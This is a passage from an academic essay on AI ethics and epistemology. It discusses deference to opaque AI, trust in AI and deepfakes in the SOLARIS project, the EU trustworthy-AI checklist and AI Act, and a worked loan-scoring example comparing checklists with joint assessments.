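The comparison with human minds defeats any demand for a guarantee, but it works less well for responsibility, because colleagues can question the neuroradiologist about a mistake and hold her to account. With an opaque system, the developers have to answer for mistakes instead. Peters argues that they can, since they choose the training data, the tests and the constraints. Russo argued along similar lines in her 2023 talk, but Peters spells out what developers would have to do to deserve trust. Much of this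 concerns how they act during design and use, so his defence of opaque AI also depends on assessing the process. Unlike Russo and her co-authors, he does not include people outside science and AI in that assessment.

### Deferring to AI as to an expert

People outside science usually defer to experts. Ross (2022), who does not discuss Russo, asks in *AI and the expert* whether they may defer to opaque AI in the same way. She points out that few people can follow a meteorologist's reasoning, but it is sensible to leave home when the meteorologist forecasts a hurricane.

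Ross adapts the philosopher John Hardwig's account of deference. Where a decision could seriously affect people's welfare, her criteria allow an opaque system if neither people nor transparent systems have done the task on the same scale, if no transparent system practically could, and if nobody can explain the opaque one in the time available. The benefits must also outweigh the harm from failure and the harm from leaving the task undone. She accepts that the criteria would rule out many current uses. They would exclude an opaque bail program, for example, if a simple points score predicted as well.

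In Ross's account, deference depends on institutions that license experts and can strike them off, not on the expert's good character. She admits that this is hard to apply to opaque AI, because such institutions earned their standing through long success, while our experience with these systems is short and has gone badly at times. She tentatively suggests measuring a system's experience in epochs instead of years. But an epoch is one pass through the training data, so a thousand epochs are more like rereading one textbook a thousand times than like a long career. Her suggestion to build several systems with different designs and different data, and see whether they agree, is more promising, though systems that learned from the arrest records of similarly biased police forces could all agree on the same mistake.

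Russo and her co-authors also refer non-experts to institutions, but non-experts must then judge those institutions. Nobody seems to have raised this objection to their argument directly. Koskinen comes close when she notes that even quality checks in science require trust in the people who carry them out.

A patient who knows no statistics can still judge a long-established regulator by its record. A new body that certifies AI has no record yet, so for now laypeople should give its certificate little weight, however competent its staff are.

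In *Responsible AI for Research*, Mussgnug, Leonelli and Vallor find a further role for non-experts in Russo's proposal. As they read it, people who cannot check a system's reliability directly can ask about values instead, such as whether the designers took care and whether their employers reward reliable work. Good answers indirectly support the belief that the system is reliable.

This explains how a non-expert can contribute to the epistemic side of the assessment. However, it treats ethical questions as clues to reliability, which is the informativeness account in reverse. If that were their only use, nobody would need to ask them once reliability could be measured well. The refused loan applicant's argument that a debt from her student days should no longer count would deserve an answer even if the lender's program were perfectly accurate.

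### Two other ways of joining the fields

Babushkina calls her approach "ethics-through-epistemology" and presents it as a step beyond applied frameworks such as Russo's. She wants a systematic theory in which moral norms for using AI depend on norms for believing its output. She focuses on what a person must do before deciding, whereas philosophers usually discuss responsibility for AI by asking whom to blame after something goes wrong. In her view, the person must examine whether the system's output is a good reason to act. The person adopting the animal should find out how the classifier works, look for other evidence, or accept that he is taking a moral risk.

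Babushkina says that the obligation to examine one's reasons is itself partly moral, because the people whom the decision could hurt are vulnerable. Her theory therefore also places an ethical requirement on belief, which brings it closer to Russo's than its name suggests. It seems at first to move only from epistemology to ethics, and Pozzi and Durán class an earlier paper that she co-wrote as mainly doing so.

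Mussgnug and colleagues say their approach is closely related to both Russo's article and Pozzi and Durán's, but they limit themselves to AI in scientific research and decline to offer a framework. They draw on Nancy Cartwright and her co-authors, who describe reliable science as a "tangle" of methods, instruments, findings and institutions that support and constrain one another. On this view, the right way to add AI depends on the particular research and its purpose. That is probably true, but it gives an auditor little guidance.

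Their main example is computing power, which a few companies and universities largely control. Excluding everyone else is unfair, and they argue that it also makes science less reliable, because fewer people with different perspectives can scrutinize the models and everyone who uses them inherits the same assumptions. Their argument gives some support to Russo's claim in her inaugural lecture that diversity and inclusion are epistemic values.

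Mussgnug and colleagues suggest, as a rule of thumb, that epistemically better AI is often ethically better too, and that in the long run the reverse is often true. Another of their examples shows that the two can conflict. Researchers use mobile phone records to estimate poverty in poorer countries, hoping to direct aid to the people who need it most. The records can reveal where people go and whom they talk to, and so far the estimates have hardly improved on simpler ways of choosing recipients. More detailed records might make the estimates more accurate, but they would also expose more of people's private lives. A joint assessment would reveal this conflict early, but someone would still have to decide how much privacy to give up for a better estimate.

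## Trust, the EU AI Act and checklists in Russo's work, 2023 to 2026

While other philosophers were responding to the 2022 article, Russo coordinated SOLARIS, a project on how deepfakes affect democracy, from February 2023 to February 2026. Deepfakes are images, videos or recordings made or altered with AI, and the best ones are very hard to tell from the real thing. According to Utrecht University, the project had partners in eight countries and an EU grant of about €2.76 million. It led Russo to ask what it means to trust an AI system or its products, and whether the law should encourage people to do so.

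### Trust in generated content

SOLARIS researchers developed a questionnaire that measures how trustworthy a video seems to its viewers. Yousefi, Conover and colleagues (2026) explain in *Deepfakes, Democracy, and the Ethics of Synthetic Media* that belief depends on both the quality of the presentation and the plausibility of the content. A skilled forger can supply both, so to find out whether a minister gave the speech in a video, a viewer has to know who recorded it, who published it and whether anyone altered it in between. The case for looking beyond the output is therefore stronger here than for the hospital's screening program, because doctors can at least compare that program's results with later diagnoses.

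In the introduction to the book, which Russo co-edited, she, Yasaman Yousefi and Lucy Conover call the deepfake crisis "ultimately a crisis of trust" and argue that detection and fact-checking alone cannot solve it. They propose a "network approach", which treats a video as one part of a system that also includes its makers, the platforms that spread it, its viewers and the law. The idea comes from actor-network theory, a school of research on science and technology that studies people and things as parts of the same networks.

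*Regulatory innovations and policy options for generative AI and digital democracy GANs* (Yousefi, McIntyre and colleagues, 2026) summarizes three studies in which the project tried this out. In the first, technical quality, emotional engagement and viewers' attitudes all influenced whether people spotted deepfakes and shared them. The second simulated the spread of a deepfake in working newsrooms. It exposed weak points in the journalists' procedures for checking material and showed how much depended on their judgement. In the third, citizens made synthetic media in workshops intended to support education and democratic participation. This study came closest to the earlier proposal to include non-experts, but making a video with an AI system differs from assessing how its developers built it.

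The policy report recommends clear labels, records of where a video came from, and better teaching about media and AI. Labels help honest publishers prove where their videos came from, but forgers will not use them. If honest publishers always used labels, a missing label would be a reason for doubt, but a weak one, because a bystander's genuine phone footage might not have one either.

### Three senses of trust

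The SOLARIS grant also paid for a 2025 paper on trust in AI and European law, *On the Relationship Between Interpersonal Trust and Technological Reliability*. In it, Caltagirone, Conover and colleagues ask whether it makes sense to call an AI system trustworthy, as EU policy does. Angelo Tumminelli and Calogero Caltagirone, of LUMSA University in Rome, conceived the paper and drafted its two sections on the nature of trust. Livio Fenga drafted the technical section and Dolores Sanchez the legal one. Russo and Conover drafted the introduction and conclusion and worked on the argument throughout.

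They take three senses of trust from the philosopher Adriano Fabris:

- *Trust* in the strict sense is a relationship between persons.
- *Trustworthiness* is what results when people extend this trust to a technical artefact.
- *Reliability* is procedural safety, meaning that a device does what its makers designed it to do, without surprises.

A lift shows how the three differ. A passenger can count on it because it has always stopped at the right floor, which is reliability. She may also assume that the engineers and inspectors did their work properly, which is trust extended to an artefact. If she knows the inspector and takes his word, that is trust between people. Most philosophers use "trustworthiness" differently, to mean the quality of deserving trust, and the word sometimes has that meaning in the paper too.

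In the section on reliability, Fenga suggests combining opaque models with ones whose equations people can read, and recommends that developers work with ethicists, regulators and specialists in the field where the system will operate.

The main argument, in the sections by Tumminelli and Caltagirone, is that trust between persons is basic to human life. Children learn it from their parents and later extend it to strangers. An artefact is the work of such strangers, so someone who depends on it also depends on its designers. We may therefore call the artefact trustworthy "by analogy", as long as we remember that we are really trusting the people behind it.

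The argument doesn't require the machine to resemble a person, although the word "analogy" might suggest a resemblance. We call food healthy because it helps keep people healthy, although food has no health of its own. Calling a lift trustworthy could work the same way.

But designers depend on firms, suppliers and regulators, and a system's reliability also depends on who uses it, for what purpose and under what conditions. Caltagirone and colleagues therefore locate trust in the whole network, citing the 2022 article's shift in focus from output to process. They add that "the model is reliable" is a convenient shorthand that can hide the people who made it reliable and who should answer for it if it fails.

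They write that AI systems are trustworthy if they "keep alive the relationship of trust" between user and programmer. This is too broad, because a fraudulent investment app can keep its users' trust until their money disappears. They come closer to a usable test when they say that credibility must also rest on verifiability, because a system can write convincing text that is false.

### Whether only people can be trusted

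The paper's main opponents say the phrase "trustworthy AI" is a mistake. The philosopher Thomas Metzinger, a member of the EU's expert group on AI, attacked the group's guidelines in a 2019 article whose title included "Ethics washing made in Europe". "Machines are not trustworthy", he wrote; "only humans can be trustworthy (or untrustworthy)". Mark Ryan argued a similar view at greater length in 2020.

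In *Trust and Trustworthiness in AI*, a survey of the debate, Durán and Pozzi (2025) broadly define trust as reliance plus an "extra factor". We rely on a bus that always comes on time. We also rely on a doctor's training, but we expect her to act in our interest too, which is why she, unlike the bus, can betray us. Philosophers disagree about whether the extra factor is goodwill, commitment or something else.

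Ryan considers three accounts of trust. The first requires the trusted party to be moved by goodwill, which an AI system does not have. The second requires it to be able to bear responsibility and blame, which an AI system cannot do. The third requires only a rational estimate that it will perform as expected. AI can meet this condition, but so can a bus, and Ryan concludes that the third account describes mere reliance. He therefore recommends replacing "trustworthy AI" with "reliable AI" or dropping the phrase.

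Some philosophers reply by crediting AI with a minimal kind of agency, but Caltagirone and colleagues do not. They agree that an AI system has no emotional states and cannot take responsibility, and they warn that treating it as a moral agent shifts responsibility away from its makers and users. They answer Metzinger and Ryan by locating the extra factor in the people in the network. Their view is close to what Durán and Pozzi call the reductive account, defended by Margit Sutrop, which holds that talk of trust in AI is really about the individuals and institutions responsible for it.

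Durán and Pozzi raise a difficulty for that account. Many systems learn and adapt, so their designers may not foresee a harmful result that a user experiences as a betrayal. But people can be responsible for what they did not foresee. A firm can promise to keep checking a system that changes after it is sold, and a customer can reasonably feel betrayed if the firm then fails to check it.

A network also makes it harder to know whom to blame. Suppose a bank's program refuses a loan because of a faulty record. The applicant may have trusted the bank, which trusted the software firm, which trusted the company that supplied the data. The bank can blame the software firm, which can blame the data supplier. The paper acknowledges that its account of trust does not settle who is legally responsible for an AI system's output or misuse, which will matter more to the applicant than the correct use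 of the word "trust".

### What the law should aim at

Much of the dispute with Ryan is about words. Both sides think that a machine can be reliable and that only people can be trusted in the full sense. They also give similar advice. The paper's conclusion, which Russo and Conover drafted, says that new regulation should focus on problems with the reliability of AI rather than on increasing trust in it.

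The legal section gives a good reason for this, citing Johann Laux, Sandra Wachter and Brent Mittelstadt. They argue that the EU's emphasis on trustworthiness is strategic, since people who trust AI will use it more and so help to realize its economic potential. A government with that aim has an interest in raising trust whether or not the systems deserve it. For example, an advertising campaign could make a lender's program more popular without changing any of its decisions. Trust might also grow, with good reason, if the program became more accurate and the lender corrected its mistakes promptly.

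Sanchez is less willing to give up the word "trust", and argues in a section of the paper that lawmakers should still be able to use it but need to define it more precisely. Sanchez also says that rules could cover everyone involved in making a system and supplying its information. This is compatible with the conclusion if the law keeps "trustworthy AI" as a label and tests reliability and conduct. For private law, the paper recommends checking whether existing liability and damages rules can deal with AI. For public bodies that use AI, it suggests starting with legal principles and moving to detailed rules later, depending on how the principles work.

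### What the EU checklist contains

The expert group published its guidelines in 2019. Its seven requirements are:

1. oversight by people, and respect for their agency;
2. safety and technical robustness;
3. privacy, along with sound governance of data;
4. transparency;
5. fairness, including diversity and non-discrimination;
6. the well-being of society and the environment;
7. accountability.

The 2025 paper misreports this list by counting diversity as a separate requirement and leaving out accountability, which keeps the total at seven. The omission matters because accountability is the requirement closest to the paper's own argument. The paper says that the list pays more attention to tangible matters such as robustness than to philosophical ones, but its version of the list lacks the requirement that covers who will answer for the system.

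The guidelines also have more in common with Russo's view than the word "checklist" suggests. The group wrote that trustworthiness must cover all the people and processes around a system throughout its life, and warned against treating the requirements as boxes to tick. In 2020, it followed the guidelines with a voluntary self-assessment list for organizations that build or use AI. One question is whether the organization consulted affected communities about the right definition of fairness, which fits the view of Russo, Schliesser and Wagemans. But the organization answers the questions itself, and nobody has to check how many people it consulted.

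The AI Act is binding. Its preamble restates the seven requirements as non-binding principles, but the Act turns parts of them into legal duties that depend on how risky a use is. The Act entered into force on 1 August 2024. Its first prohibitions began to apply on 2 February 2025, which the 2025 paper mistakenly gives as the date of enactment. The duties for high-risk systems apply from later dates.

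### One loan-scoring system, two assessments

Systems that assess people's creditworthiness are on the Act's high-risk list, so they make a good test of the two approaches. For example, a bank might buy a program that estimates each applicant's chance of repaying a loan, then automatically lend to anyone with a chance of at least 90 per cent and refuse everyone else.

| | Checklist | Joint assessment |
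|---|---|---|
| What it asks | Has the organization met each requirement, for example by testing accuracy and documenting the data? | What did people decide at each stage, on what evidence, and whose interests did they count? |
| When | Mostly at fixed points, such as before release or after a major change | From the choice of purpose onwards, and again whenever the use changes |
| Of whom | The software firm and the bank | The same organizations, with applicants and loan officers also asking questions |
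| What it can miss | A bad decision that satisfies every item, or a conflict between two items | A technical fault that nobody thought to ask about, and a point at which to say yes or no |

A checklist can miss a decision such as the 90 per cent cut-off. Suppose the bank earns €500 on a loan that the customer repays and loses €4,500 on one that she does not. If *p* is the chance of repayment, the bank expects to gain when 500*p* is greater than 4,500(1 − *p*), or when *p* is above 0.9. The calculation is correct, and the bank can document it.

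However, it counts only the bank's money. Suppose an applicant who would have repaid loses the equivalent of €1,000 when she is refused, perhaps because she cannot buy the car she needs for work. Counting that loss lowers the break-even point to 0.75. But a default hurts the borrower too, and if it costs her €3,000 in fees and future credit, the point rises again to about 0.83. So applicants' interests can count both for and against lending to more people, and the bank will not know the size of either loss unless it asks people who have been refused or have defaulted.

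Transparency leaves a similar gap. Durán and Pozzi describe a method that measures how much each piece of information about a person contributed to a program's output. In their example, a program classed a 23-year-old man from Vietnam as having a low income although he had $14,000 in capital gains. This was surprising because only 2.1 per cent of people with gains above $10,000 were reported as having low incomes. The method showed that his marital status, family relationship and education had contributed most to the result, not his ethnicity or country of origin.

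If the bank's program worked like this, the bank could explain its decisions and show that ethnicity had little direct influence on them. It could then tick a box for transparency and perhaps another for non-discrimination. A refused applicant could learn from the explanation that being single counted against him, but he might still ask why it should, and the explanation does not answer that question.

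In the United States, lawmakers have already answered it by forbidding lenders to discriminate by marital status. A checklist that included this rule would catch the problem faster than a discussion would. Once people have settled a moral question, a rule is usually the best way to make sure everyone remembers the answer. A joint assessment is more useful for questions that are still unsettled, or that nobody noticed when writing the checklist.

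Requirements can also conflict. Like the hospital, the bank cannot test how its program treats ethnic minorities unless it records ethnicity, but privacy is a reason not to record it. A team that checks privacy and fairness separately could approve both without ever running the test. The AI Act addresses this conflict by letting makers of high-risk systems process sensitive data to detect bias, under strict conditions. When no rule covers a conflict, someone has to consider both requirements together.

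Both approaches face problems over time. Durán and Pozzi discuss Andrea Ferrario and colleagues' view that a doctor begins to trust an AI system when she relies on it without continuing to check it. A bank might do the same after its program passes an assessment. If unemployment then rises, the program's estimates may be wrong within months. A joint assessment covers use as well as design, so it should catch this, but only if people keep taking part. The AI Act requires makers of high-risk systems to keep monitoring them after sale, and this is more likely to continue for years than an open-ended inquiry.

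There is a broader case for checklists. An auditor can see whether a required document exists and whether its figures are right. A regulator can compare two banks that answered the same questions, and can fine one that broke a binding rule. Joint assessments at the same two banks might both be thoughtful but have nothing in common. A checklist also helps assessors cover issues outside their own interests, since a group that cares deeply about fairness may forget to ask whether anyone could hack the program.

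These advantages depend on who does the checking. For credit scoring, the AI Act generally lets the maker check its own program for conformity before sale, so a completed form does not show that anyone independent has examined it. An applicant who relies on the form must still judge the institutions behind it, like the non-expert in the 2022 dialogue about a refused loan.

Without binding rules, a panel of applicants could object to the 90 per cent cut-off during a joint assessment and the bank could leave it unchanged. One remedy would be a new checklist item requiring the bank to record who took part, what they objected to and how it responded. A supervisor could then ask the bank to defend the cut-off, and a refused applicant could at least find out who had chosen it and why.
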